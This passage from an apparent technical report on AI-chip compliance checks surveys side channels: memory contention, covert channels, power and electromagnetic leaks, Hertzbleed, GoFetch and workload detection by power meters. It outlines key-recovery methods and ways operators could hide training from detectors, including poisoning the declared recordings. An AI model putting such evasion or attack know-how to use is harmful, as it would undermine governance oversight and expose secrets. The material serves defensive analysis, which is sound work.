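### Two defences and their costs

One defence is to put customers who do not trust each other on separate memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim that shared the attacker's controller raised the read time by 336 nanoseconds from an idle level of 845, while a victim on the other controller raised it by 0.3 nanoseconds. However, a two-processor server arranged this way has room for only two mutually distrusting groups. Song and colleagues did not measure this defence's effect on performance.

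The other defence, footprint flattening, makes the victim touch the same number of pages whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues padded the smaller of two footprints and let the attacker retrain on the padded traffic. The attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 without padding to 0.70 with a 64 MiB pad and to 0.47, which is chance, with 256 MiB. The victim must keep touching all 256 MiB, and the overhead on a real workload is unknown. Padding also leaves differences in speed, which still affect the signal.

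### A check that copies weights through host memory

A check that hashes weights on the host's processor must first copy them from the accelerator to host memory, which is the transfer direction that leaked. Copying 20 GB of weights would write to about 5 million pages, far more than the number at which the signal stops growing. The signal would therefore be about as strong for 20 GB as for 60 GB, and making the memory footprint uniform would not help.

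A co-tenant could estimate the size of a model's weights from how long the check takes to copy them, because the copy disturbs the shared hardware for as long as it lasts. In a test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues estimated the duration of a transfer with an average error of 0.51 seconds, which corresponds to about 5 GB at 10 GB/s. The co-tenant would not need to see the verifier's request or the verdict.

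How much new information the check reveals depends on the job. Loading a model moves data from the host to the accelerator, which barely disturbs the attacker's reads, so the check could expose the model's size when loading did not reveal it. A training job that regularly saves snapshots of its weights through host memory already moves data in the opposite direction, which the attacker can detect, so the check would add little.

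Copying the weights through a small, reused buffer should weaken the signal. In the workstation tests, writes spanning 4 MiB were only slightly distinguishable from an idle victim, while writes spanning 16 MiB or more were completely distinguishable. The 64 MB buffer considered earlier for hiding the model's total size from page faults would be too large. Hashing inside a small buffer should also produce little signal, because a program on the host's processor produced the signal only when its data exceeded the processor's 82.5 MB cache.

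A check on the chip that reads the HBM directly avoids this path almost entirely, because only the request and the signed verdict would pass through host memory, and they fit on a single page. These conclusions are inferences from Song and colleagues' measurements, since no one has run a compliance check beside their attacker.

### A check that sends data on purpose

A workload owner may also worry that whoever wrote the check hid a transmitter in it. A program can signal to an accomplice by deliberately creating contention that the accomplice detects through timing, which is called a covert channel. The check could then disclose more than its one-bit verdict.

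Song and colleagues sent a 512-bit message between GPUs at 20 bits per second without an error. At that speed, a check would need about 96 minutes to send the names and dimensions of the 288 tensors in the earlier example, and about 165 years to send all 13 GB of weights.

Sharing a single GPU is much riskier. Han and Talbot sent data at 44 million bits per second on an H100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. At that rate, sending 13 GB would take about 40 minutes. The sender and receiver ran at the same time under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU. Publishing the check's code so that the owner can audit it, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would address the risk more directly than trying to block leaks through every shared component.

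### How a check slows the job

Even without a co-tenant, the check competes with the job it examines for memory bandwidth. If the job is already using all of an H100's bandwidth, a check that reads 20 GB delays the job by about 6.7 milliseconds in total, however slowly the check reads.

A slower check spreads the slowdown over more of the job. At 10 GB/s, the check uses a third of 1% of the bandwidth for 2 seconds. In a training run with one-second steps, two steps would each take about 3.3 milliseconds longer. A 60 GB check would lengthen six steps by that amount each. An observer who could see which steps were affected could tell when the check ran and, from how many there were, roughly how much it read.

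A single 3.3-millisecond delay is easy to miss. If step times normally vary by 10 milliseconds, an observer would need to average over 144 checks, or six days of hourly checks, to distinguish slowed steps from ordinary ones, according to the formula given earlier for random delays. The observer also needs to know when the checks happen, which a regular schedule would make easy.

Accelerators that train a model together usually wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so a delay on one chip spreads to the others. If a check delays each of 1,000 chips by 6.7 milliseconds, the job loses about 6.7 milliseconds when all the chips run it during the same step, but about 6.7 seconds when they take turns. Running the checks together saves time but creates one clear pause that anyone watching the cluster's network could look for. Customers of a model in service might notice a similar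 pause in its answers.

The effect could be much larger if the check ran on the accelerator's compute units instead of a separate core. Han and Talbot found that a group of 32 threads that keeps the load/store unit full can block the memory accesses of a program that started later. On an H100, one such group slowed a matrix multiplication 563-fold, because the multiplication could not finish until its last part did. A program that performed no memory loads slowed by a factor of at most 1.4.

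Han and Talbot designed their program to cause this delay, and an ordinary check would rarely keep the unit so busy. The order in which programs start also matters. If the job started first and kept the unit full, the check would have to wait, and its running time would partly reflect how heavily the job was using memory.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature stops this kind of blocking by dividing a GPU into partitions, each with its own multiprocessors. Using it would require reserving part of the accelerator for the check, even when no check was running. There appear to be no published measurements of how much a compliance check slows a training step on any of these designs.

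## Power draw, electromagnetic emission and clock frequency

A co-tenant must run code on the same server to observe a check through shared hardware. A sensor on the power supply works without running code on the machine, and the workload owner cannot switch it off from software. Proposals to put power meters in data centres rely on these two properties, which also help an attacker with a meter or an antenna.

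The chip's power supply reflects both the accelerator's job and the compliance check. The job can draw up to 1,200 W, and the pattern of its power draw may show whether the chip is training a model or serving one. A check on a secure element adds perhaps a few watts, and that small addition may show what the check examined.

### Why power depends on data and operations

Chips represent bits as electrical charge on wires and transistor gates. Changing a bit charges or discharges part of the circuit, which costs energy, while a bit that keeps its value costs almost nothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power:

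*P* = *αCV*²*f* + *P*₀

*C* is the capacitance of the logic (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and *P*₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of what it computes. *α* is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle.

The data affects the activity factor *α*. Writing the byte 255 to a register that holds zero flips eight bits, while writing 1 flips only one. Attackers often approximate this effect with the Hamming weight, the number of ones in a value. The operation also affects the capacitance *C*, because multiplying 32-bit numbers uses more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones.

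Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on one NVIDIA A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. Energy per operation varied 13.5-fold with the format, about 1.9-fold with the values and only 4% with the memory location. An accelerator multiplying zeros therefore uses roughly half as much energy as one multiplying values chosen to flip many bits, at the same speed and in the same format.

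Changing currents also produce electromagnetic fields. A small probe held over a chip picks up much the same variations as a power meter, and it can single out one part of the chip.

### Reading one trace or averaging many

A trace is a series of power or electromagnetic field readings taken during a computation. One trace can be enough to distinguish a program's steps if they look different in the readings. In the weight-hashing check, the pause between two tensors might appear as a short dip, so an observer could count the layers and time each one without statistical analysis.

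Smaller differences, such as those caused by a single byte, disappear in the noise of one trace, so an attacker who wants an encryption key combines many traces.

1. The attacker records the power while the device encrypts many different known messages with the same key.
2. For each of the 256 possible values of the first key byte, the attacker calculates an intermediate result for every message and its Hamming weight.
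3. The correct value gives predictions that rise and fall with the measured power, and the wrong values do not.

Guessing a 128-bit key one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of 2¹²⁸ for the whole key at once. When the noise has a standard deviation of 100 mW, distinguishing two values whose power draw differs by 1 mW takes about (4 × 100/1)² = 160,000 traces, by the formula given earlier for random delays.

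Averaging works on anything that the check reuses, such as a long-term encryption key or the weights of an unchanged model. It doesn't work directly on an ECDSA nonce, which the attacker has to recover from the trace of a single signature.

Hashing also leaks more through power draw than through memory access, because SHA-256's power draw depends on the bits it processes. An observer with copies of the ten approved models could predict the power draw for each and see which prediction fits, even if all ten are the same size. If the data-dependent signal were a thousand times smaller than the noise, the observer would need about 16 million of SHA-256's 64-byte blocks, or 1 GB of weights, so one run of the check would be enough. The observer would also need a probe fast enough to follow individual blocks. This estimate is an inference from how key-recovery attacks work, and nobody has tested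 it on a compliance check.

### PLATYPUS and Hertzbleed

PLATYPUS, an attack that Lipp, Kogler and colleagues disclosed in 2020, measures power draw in software, without the probe and oscilloscope that attackers used to need. Intel processors report their energy use through an interface called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which any program on Linux could read at the time. The readings were far too coarse to show single operations, but by averaging many of them, Lipp and colleagues could tell instructions apart and detect the Hamming weight of the data.

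Lipp and colleagues used power measurements to recover AES keys from an SGX enclave in 26 to 277 hours, depending on how much else the machine was doing. The enclave used the processor's built-in AES instructions, which resist cache attacks because they have no lookup tables. With an administrator's control over the enclave's execution, they also recovered an RSA key in about 100 minutes.

Intel and AMD then removed ordinary programs' access to these readings on Linux. According to *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023), Intel also added random noise to the reported values and changed how often they update. *DeepTheft* (2023) reports that programs could still read the interface from inside containers of the then-current version of Docker, a common tool for packaging software, and on certain machines rented from Amazon. Its attack used the readings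 to reconstruct the architectures of neural networks running on the processor. A foreign cloud operator could try the same attack on a compliance check running in an enclave on its host.

Hertzbleed, published by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues in 2022, removed the need for power readings. A modern processor lowers its clock frequency when it reaches a power or temperature limit, so data that takes more energy to process can make a program run more slowly, even if the number of clock cycles stays the same. An attacker across a network can measure that delay.

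Wang and colleagues attacked SIKE, an encryption scheme that cryptographers broke mathematically later that year, by sending a server specially chosen messages. If one bit of the secret key differed from the bit before it, the calculation kept producing zeros, drew less power and finished sooner. The attack recovered the full key in 36 hours from one SIKE library and in 89 hours from another, although both libraries avoided secret-dependent branches and memory accesses.

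This could affect a compliance check if the check's own data changes the clock frequency, or if the job changes it by using up power that the two share. During the A100 measurements the clock moved between 1,275 and 1,410 MHz. A check on the compute units that took 2 seconds at the higher frequency would take 2.2 seconds at the lower one, so its duration could partly reveal how hard the chip was working. A secure element with its own fixed clock avoids both problems.

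### CSI-NN and EUCLEAK

Researchers have used electromagnetic probes to recover models and signing keys, the two main secrets in a compliance check. CSI-NN, by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), was an early attack on neural networks running on two microcontrollers, small processors that perform roughly one operation at a time. Repeating patterns in the recorded emissions revealed the number of layers and neurons, and the duration of each neuron's final step revealed which mathematical function it used. The researchers then recovered the weights by correlating guessed values with the measured field over many known inputs. Their copy of a network that recognised handwritten digits was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original.

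Accelerators are harder targets because they perform thousands of multiplications at once, and the electromagnetic signals blend together. Researchers have still extended the attacks to them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists among earlier work a 2026 study by Xiao, Feng and colleagues that recovers model architectures from a GPU's emissions at long range. A check that runs on a small, simple processor would be more like the CSI-NN microcontrollers than a GPU.

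Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, published the EUCLEAK attack in 2024. It targets the Infineon secure element in the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to accounts. An ECDSA signature requires the inverse of the nonce, *k*⁻¹ in the signing equation given earlier. Infineon's library calculated inverses with a method whose steps depend on the number being inverted. Roche observed those steps with an electromagnetic probe and used them to work out the nonce and then the private key.

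The attacker needs to have the device for a few minutes, open its case and use about €11,000 of equipment. Roche concluded that every Infineon security chip running the library was affected, including the company's TPMs. The library had passed about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years. Moghimi and colleagues' timing tests had not exposed an Infineon TPM's nonces, but a probe can detect differences in individual steps that may not be visible in the total time.

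A workload owner that keeps the accelerators in its own building has months to do what Roche did in minutes. The flexHEG proposals include a tamper-evident enclosure to counter this, because an attacker generally has to bring the probe within millimetres of the chip. The enclosure would have to keep probes out as well as show that someone had cut into it.

### What a meter shows about the job

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how well an outsider can identify a job from its power draw. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

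Training stands out because of the optimiser update, which adjusts the weights. The compute units spend much of this step waiting for memory, so power draw briefly dips, and nothing similar happens during inference. Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points.

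Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's own counters instead. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of GPU. Classifiers fitted on one type of data-centre GPU remained more than 90% accurate on another. But the operator's software passes the readings on and could falsify them. Both teams also tested operators who disguised training as something else. Detection stayed high against most disguises but dropped against a few that the classifiers had not seen.

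*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a third experiment, which recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model. Kimpson gave the detector only examples of declared work, so that it would flag anything else. When he left out recordings of prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, the detector flagged all prefill as undeclared. The meter therefore detects a finer difference, between a model reading prompts and one writing answers.

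The evidence is weaker above the level of a single chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes earlier measurements of GPUs, servers and racks in a cloud data centre. Training left about 3% of the power capacity unused, because the accelerators reach their peaks together, while inference left about 21%. The difference is visible, but the measurements did not include a test of whether a meter could classify an unknown job.

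Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulation to study the power draw of a whole site in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, all the accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. Their detector looks for this rhythm and tracks it as it drifts. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second smooths the rhythm out.

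| Experiment | Where the readings came from | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cables of one H200 | Separate training, inference and other work | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine GPU types, 1,404 runs | Separate training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply cables of one H200 | Flag training hidden among declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
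| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | Detect a large, undisguised training run | At least 96% of runs, with 1% false alarms |

Nobody appears to have published results on classifying real jobs from a rack or site meter. If the simulation is right, a site meter would also reveal how long each training step takes, which depends on the size of the model and how the owner has spread it across the accelerators.

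### How much power the check adds

A secure element that drew 3 W while running a check would use 0.25% of the 1,200 W that NVIDIA's B200 can draw. A guarantee processor that could recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 multiprocessors would need about 6 W if it were as efficient as the accelerator.

The accelerator's power varies by much more than the 3 W that the check adds. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 W, with the highest reading straight after a heavy computation. Even that idle range is 11 times the power of the check. If the accelerator's power fluctuates with a standard deviation of 30 W from one second to the next, an observer needs (4 × 30/3)² = 1,600 readings to detect an extra 3 W reliably. At one reading per second, collecting them from a 2-second check that runs every hour would take 33 days, and the observer would learn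 little more than that a check had run.

Checks are easier to detect from outside when many accelerators run them at the same moment. If 1,000 accelerators serve unrelated users, their power fluctuations partly cancel, and the total varies by only about 950 W. A thousand simultaneous checks add 3,000 W, so a site meter could detect them in two readings. The fluctuations would not cancel in a training run, where the accelerators' power rises and falls together. Synchronising the checks keeps the delay to a large job short, as the previous section showed, but makes them easier to detect in a serving cluster.

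The check's small signal matters most in two situations. The first is when a sensor measures the secure element's own supply. The check's 3 W is then the whole signal, and the trace could show when the check starts and stops, where one tensor ends and the next begins, and how the element signs the verdict. Only someone with physical access can place such a sensor, meaning the workload owner, the cloud operator or an on-site inspector.

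The board's layout determines which meters can detect the element's power draw. Kimpson's probe measured the accelerator's auxiliary cables and missed any current that arrived through the PCIe slot. It would also miss a guarantee processor plugged into its own slot. An element on the accelerator's die has no separate supply for an attacker to tap, but it isn't fully isolated from the rest of the chip. *SleepWalk* (2025) describes a study in which one processor core's power signature crossed into other parts of the chip along shared supply lines.

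The check also uses energy outside the secure element. Kimpson and colleagues cite a figure that a read from off-chip memory uses roughly a hundred times as much energy as a read from on-chip memory. A check that reads 20 GB of weights therefore makes the HBM draw extra power, which a meter on the accelerator's supply would include in its reading.

In the second situation, the check uses the accelerator's compute units, for example to recompute part of the job. This could raise the power draw of a lightly loaded chip by several hundred watts. One power reading would show when the check ran, and a faster meter might show the number format and the kind of operation. Recomputing a few layers of the owner's model would produce a short, regular sample of the signal that researchers already use to identify jobs. This would give an observer new information only if they couldn't already see the same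 pattern in the job itself.

A check of this kind could also set off a false alarm in a power-based detector. Kimpson's detector flags any activity that differs from the recordings of declared work, so it would probably flag the check too. To prevent this, the verifier would have to include the check in those recordings.

### Using power as evidence of compliance

The existing flexHEG prototype is a separate component that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these measurements could identify types of job, detect unusual computation and confirm information from other sources.

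The H200 experiments support the first two uses, at least for one chip at a time. Kimpson's detector caught all 188 periods of training that he hid among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the detector depends on honest recordings. When he added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, it missed every window of one hidden training run and raised no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning.

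Power draw is poor evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an operator could do without pushing total energy use above what the declared work could explain. On an A100, declared work in a 16-bit format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the data. An operator can run it at the low end, but the verifier has to allow for the high end, which leaves 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for hidden work. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so an operator could fit in about two for every declared operation.

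The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, hidden work is at most 116% of what the chip could have done in the declared format during the period. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This bound assumes every condition favours the operator at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%.

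The verifier can reduce the worst case to 5.9% by learning more about the job. In the strictest version, it reruns the declared work and observes the clock and voltage at which the accelerator ran. This makes it much harder for the operator to claim that honest work used the extra energy.

Each of these improvements strengthens the evidence by giving the verifier more information about the job. A verifier using Kimpson's detector needs recordings of every kind of work the owner declares. The same recordings would let the verifier work out, hour by hour, when the cluster is idle or busy and how much of its time goes to reading prompts or writing answers. An AI company might regard its daily pattern of demand as a trade secret, and under an international agreement a rival state would hold the data.

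One remedy is to analyse the readings inside the enclosure and release only a verdict, as the flexHEG proposals intend for other evidence. The owner would then have to trust that the component sends nothing else, and the verifier would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the sensor. A verifier that insists on its own external meter could use a less detailed one. In the simulation of a whole site, two readings a second were enough to detect large training runs, whereas the experiments with current probes on a single chip used at least 38,000 a second. A slow site meter would still show the cluster's total load over the day, but not the details of each accelerator's work.

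## Constant-time code and where it stops helping

Many of the attacks described so far work because a program's behaviour changes with a secret. The faulty TPMs skipped the leading zeros of a nonce, for example, and the AES programs read table entries that depended on the key. Cryptographers prevent this by writing constant-time code, in which secret values never affect which instructions run, which memory addresses they use or how long they take. Despite its name, constant-time code may still take longer on a longer input.

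A compliance check needs constant-time code for its cryptography, especially for signing verdicts. Constant-time code does much less to hide the size of the owner's model.

### Three rules

The first rule forbids branches that depend on a secret. A natural way to compare two 32-byte hashes breaks this rule by stopping at the first difference:

```
function equal(a, b):
    for i = 0 to 31:
        if a[i] != b[i]: return 0
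    return 1
```

If one of the values is secret and an attacker can submit guesses for it, the running time shows how many leading bytes of each guess are right. The attacker can then find the value one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. The constant-time version always reads all 32 bytes:

```
function equal(a, b):
    diff = 0
    for i = 0 to 31:
        diff = diff OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
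    return (diff - 1) >> 31    // unsigned 32-bit arithmetic
```

XOR gives zero where two bytes match, and OR preserves any difference. The last line returns 1 if `diff` is zero and 0 otherwise, without a branch.

The weight-hashing check would run this function against all ten approved fingerprints and combine the results with OR. Its page accesses, cache accesses and instruction count would then be identical for every approved model, which would remove the 3.3 bits an attacker could get by counting instructions.

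The second rule forbids memory addresses that depend on a secret. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *GoFetch*, call this the "cornerstone defense" against attacks on a processor's internal workings. A table lookup breaks the rule, and the usual fix is to read every entry and keep only the one needed:

```
// Before
x = table[secret]

// After
x = 0
for i = 0 to 255:
    mask = 0 - same(i, secret)    // all ones if i = secret, else all zeros
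    x = x OR (table[i] AND mask)
```

Here `same` compares two numbers without branching, as `equal` does for hashes. The fix replaces one read with 256. The same fix for a tokenizer with 100,000 entries would need 100,000 reads per lookup.

Lower-overhead fixes have a poor record on GPUs. Han and Talbot describe how early attacks on AES counted the cache lines that a group of threads touched. A change in cache design stopped that method, but researchers recovered keys again by also using the difference between cache hits and misses. Others used bank conflicts, and removing those conflicts did not stop Han and Talbot's own attack. They note that one can judge a defence only against known channels. Reading the whole lookup table in a fixed order avoids the problem because no address depends on the key.

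The third rule forbids using secrets in instructions whose duration depends on the values they process. Division is the usual example, since many processors divide small numbers faster than large ones. Suppose an agreement limits the average number of operations per accelerator:

```
// Before
pass = (total / count) <= limit

// After
pass = total <= (limit * count)
```

Multiplication takes a fixed time on most modern processors, but some small microcontrollers multiply small numbers faster, so a programmer has to check the particular chip. Multiplying instead of dividing also makes the check more accurate, because integer division rounds down and would let a slight excess through. Many host processors slow down on floating-point numbers extremely close to zero, which could affect a check that recomputes part of a model's arithmetic.

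### The length of the input is public

Constant-time code protects the contents of an input but treats its length as public. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training neural networks inside enclaves, formally defines a related property, obliviousness, in the same way. A computation is oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory access patterns that an observer cannot tell apart. The definition does not cover inputs of different lengths.

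Revealing the length of an encrypted message does little harm, because anyone watching the network can usually see it already. In a compliance check, though, the length may be what the owner wants to hide. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so 20 GB of weights takes 312.5 million blocks and 60 GB takes 937.5 million. A constant-time implementation spends the same time on every block, whatever the values of the weights, so the total duration measures the model's size more precisely.

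Whether a program follows the rules therefore depends on which of its inputs count as secret. The loop that hashes the weights is constant-time if only the values of the weights are secret. If the number of weights is also secret, the loop breaks the first rule, because that number determines when it stops. The same applies to other loops in the checks discussed so far.

| Length that controls the loop | What the loop does | What the length reveals |
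|---|---|---|
| Bytes of weights | Hashes the weights | Size of the model |
| Number and sizes of the tensors | Hashes each tensor separately | Architecture of the model |
| Entries in the operation log | Adds up the operations | Number of accelerators |
| Bytes in the kernel log | Reviews the job for signs of cheating | How many kernels the job launched |

The flexHEG specification leaves this gap open because it requires protection against timing and power leaks only for cryptographic algorithms. Petrie and Aarne also want the whole system to resist non-invasive attacks, but their stated reason is to stop attackers from bypassing the guarantees at scale. A guarantee processor with leak-free hashing and signing code would meet the cryptographic requirement, yet it could still take 2 seconds to answer for one model and 6 seconds for another.

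A stricter specification could list the facts about a job that the check must protect, such as the size of the model and the number of accelerators, and apply the three rules to the whole program. A loop over the weights would then have to run to a fixed limit instead of stopping at the last weight, which would make every check as slow as the largest one.

### Data-oblivious algorithms

The three rules are easy to follow in a hash function, which performs the same steps on any data of a given length. They are harder to follow in sorting, searching and merging because each step of the usual methods depends on the data. A data-oblivious algorithm's entire sequence of memory accesses depends only on public quantities.

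In the flexHEG operation counter, for example, an accelerator that receives another's log has to merge it with its own, keeping the higher count for any device listed in both. The ordinary method goes through the two sorted lists together, always moving forward in the list with the smaller identifier. An observer who can follow the memory reads learns how the identifiers interleave. This gives information about which accelerators exchange data, which could expose how the owner has divided the model across the cluster.

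A sorting network avoids this by comparing fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order. After each comparison it writes both entries back, whether or not it swapped them. A design that Kenneth Batcher published in 1968 merges two logs of 16,384 entries each in 229,377 comparisons, about seven times the ordinary method's maximum. A final pass compares neighbouring entries and, where two identifiers match, keeps the higher count and replaces the other entry with a dummy. The dummies stay in the log because removing them would reveal how many accelerators the two logs had in common.

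Programmers can also use oblivious RAM (ORAM), a general tool that hides which item a program is accessing by making extra reads and writes and periodically reshuffling the data. Qu and colleagues note that the observer then learns only the number of operations. ORAM would therefore hide the order in which a check reads a model's tensors but not how much it reads.

An enclave program has to hide its accesses to protected memory as well as its traffic with memory outside the enclave. Qu and colleagues call a program that does both doubly oblivious. A guarantee processor has a similar boundary between its own cache and the accelerator's HBM.

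In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues applied data-oblivious processing to machine learning. They wanted several organisations to train a model on their combined data inside an SGX enclave without showing the data to each other. They designed data-oblivious versions of five methods, including neural networks, decision trees and k-means clustering, and tested them on Intel Skylake processors. The overheads were several orders of magnitude lower than those of cryptographic protocols that do the same job without trusted hardware. Those protocols are very slow, so beating them is a low bar, but the result suggests that a check inside protected hardware could use some oblivious processing without becoming too slow.

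### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

Dense matrix multiplication is already almost data-oblivious. It performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever numbers the matrices contain, and no memory address depends on a value, so the access pattern reveals only the dimensions. Power draw still varies with the values, and Hertzbleed showed that this variation can change a program's running time even when its code is constant-time.

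Many newer models skip part of the arithmetic to save time, and what they skip depends on the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 26 such layers. Each layer has 64 experts and uses six of them per token. The model's software runs the experts one after another, and an expert that handles more tokens takes longer.

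Ding and colleagues first recorded the routing directly to see how much it depends on the text. Of the 1,664 experts, 353 had significantly different workloads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and 85 did between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. They then recovered the routing through side channels on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU.

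| Target | Attack using the exact routing | Attack on the host processor | Attack on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private details in health-related prompts | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the model's answers | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The prompts followed templates, and accuracy fell sharply on unstructured text. The attacker on the host processor shared a core and a software library with the victim, and the attacker on the GPU had access to the GPU's performance counters or shared a library with the victim. With three other workloads competing on the machine, the share of experts the attacker identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the host processor and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

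A check that only hashes the weights reads every expert, whatever the router chose. When a check instead recomputes a random sample of the job's results, the guarantee processor would save time by loading only the experts that the router chose for the sampled tokens. A foreign cloud operator who could see which parts of memory it read might infer some of the users' text. The check would reveal little more if the operator could already observe the routing in the job itself. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) advises operators to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text.

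The simplest way to hide the routing is to run every expert and discard the results the model does not need. *SecMoE* (2026) describes this approach for servers that process encrypted requests. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite it would mean running 64 experts instead of six, almost 11 times as much expert computation. *SecMoE* proposes encrypting the choice instead, so that the server computes only the selected experts without learning which they are. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports cutting routing leakage to near chance in a genome model with 15.1 billion parameters by combining padding of each layer with other measures. These include compression and smaller number formats, which speed the system up, so the result does not show how much padding alone would slow it down. Both systems rely on cryptography instead of trusted hardware, so their running times are a poor guide to those of a check on a guarantee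 processor.

Sparse models raise a similar problem. Some networks have an output layer with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and training is faster if each example activates only the few that matter. The choice of neurons depends on the example, so the memory accesses reveal information about it. Qu and colleagues' system hides this choice from an attacker who controls the host and can see which pages and cache lines a protected Intel TDX virtual machine uses. They chose a CPU because GPUs handle such irregular memory access poorly.

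On Qu and colleagues' largest dataset, a batch of 32 examples took 208 hours with a standard ORAM and about 26 minutes with TENNOR on 44 virtual processors. Even 26 minutes is a long time for one batch, so hiding an irregular access pattern can be very slow. A fixed pattern can add far less time. TENNOR normally lets the observer see which input features are non-zero. The researchers calculated that hiding this too, by processing every feature in order, would add at most 0.07% to the running time on 44 threads.

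### Compilers can undo constant-time code

The three rules apply to the instructions the processor runs, but programmers usually write source code and leave a compiler to translate it. The compiler must preserve the program's results but is free to change its timing. In the constant-time `equal` function, it could add an early exit, because the answer cannot change once `diff` is non-zero. In the table lookup, it could replace the mask arithmetic with a branch, because the mask is always all ones or all zeros.

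*Breaking Bad* (2024) examines this problem in eight popular cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL and wolfSSL, compiled with nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM. With seven optimisation levels, this produced 6,608 compiled programs, which took about seven days of computing time to analyse. Some libraries were not constant-time even in their source code, for example because they implemented AES with lookup tables.

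Qu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in TENNOR. They guarantee that the algorithm is oblivious but do not claim that the compiled program remains so.

Publishing the source code, as Petrie and Aarne propose, is therefore not enough for an international agreement. Rival states would also need to examine the compiled program, confirm that it matches the source, and approve that exact file. Recompiling the source with a newer compiler would require another review. Writing the most sensitive routines in assembly language, which specifies the processor's instructions directly, leaves the compiler much less room to change them.

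### Prefetchers and data-independent timing modes

A processor can also break the constant-time rules while running a program that follows them. To save time, a prefetcher predicts which data the program will need and loads it into the cache early. Most prefetchers base their predictions only on the addresses the program has used. A data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP) also uses the contents of memory and, if a value resembles an address, may load the data at that address. A secret value can then determine a memory access that the program never requested.

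Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues found such a prefetcher in Apple's A14, M1 and M1 Max processors and named their attack Augury. After a program follows the first three addresses in a list, the prefetcher reads further entries and loads the data they point to. This can leak values that no instruction has read, even transiently, so defences that track what the processor core reads do not help. The researchers considered the danger limited at the time because Augury could leak only addresses and they had not built a complete attack with it.

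GoFetch followed in 2024 and was much more serious. According to the *GoFetch* website, Apple's prefetcher treats any value loaded from memory as a possible address, even when the program is not working through a list. The attacker sends a cryptographic program inputs chosen so that, if a guess at some bits of the key is correct, an intermediate result looks like an address and the prefetcher acts on it. The attacker detects the resulting change in the cache and moves on to the next bits.

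The GoFetch team extracted keys on M1 machines from constant-time implementations of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, RSA, Kyber and Dilithium. M2 and M3 processors showed similar exploitable behavior. Dilithium is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor's signatures to have that protection. A workload owner might influence the data a check signs, for example by changing their model, but nobody has shown whether this would give enough control for such an attack.

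Arm's DIT and Intel's DOIT are processor modes that make the timing of certain instructions independent of their data. A program or operating system switches either mode on by setting a bit in the processor. GoFetch tested whether these modes also stop the prefetcher.

| Processor | Effect of the mode on the prefetcher |
|---|---|
| Apple M1 and M2 | DIT does not disable it |
| Apple M3 | DIT disables it |
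| Intel Raptor Lake | DOIT can disable it |

In April 2024 the developer Hector Martin found a separate setting that disables the prefetcher on M1 and M2 processors, but macOS did not support it at the time. Intel's prefetcher is more selective than Apple's and resisted the original attack. In December 2024 the team announced new techniques that can leak information through Intel's prefetcher even when the value it follows is not a valid address.

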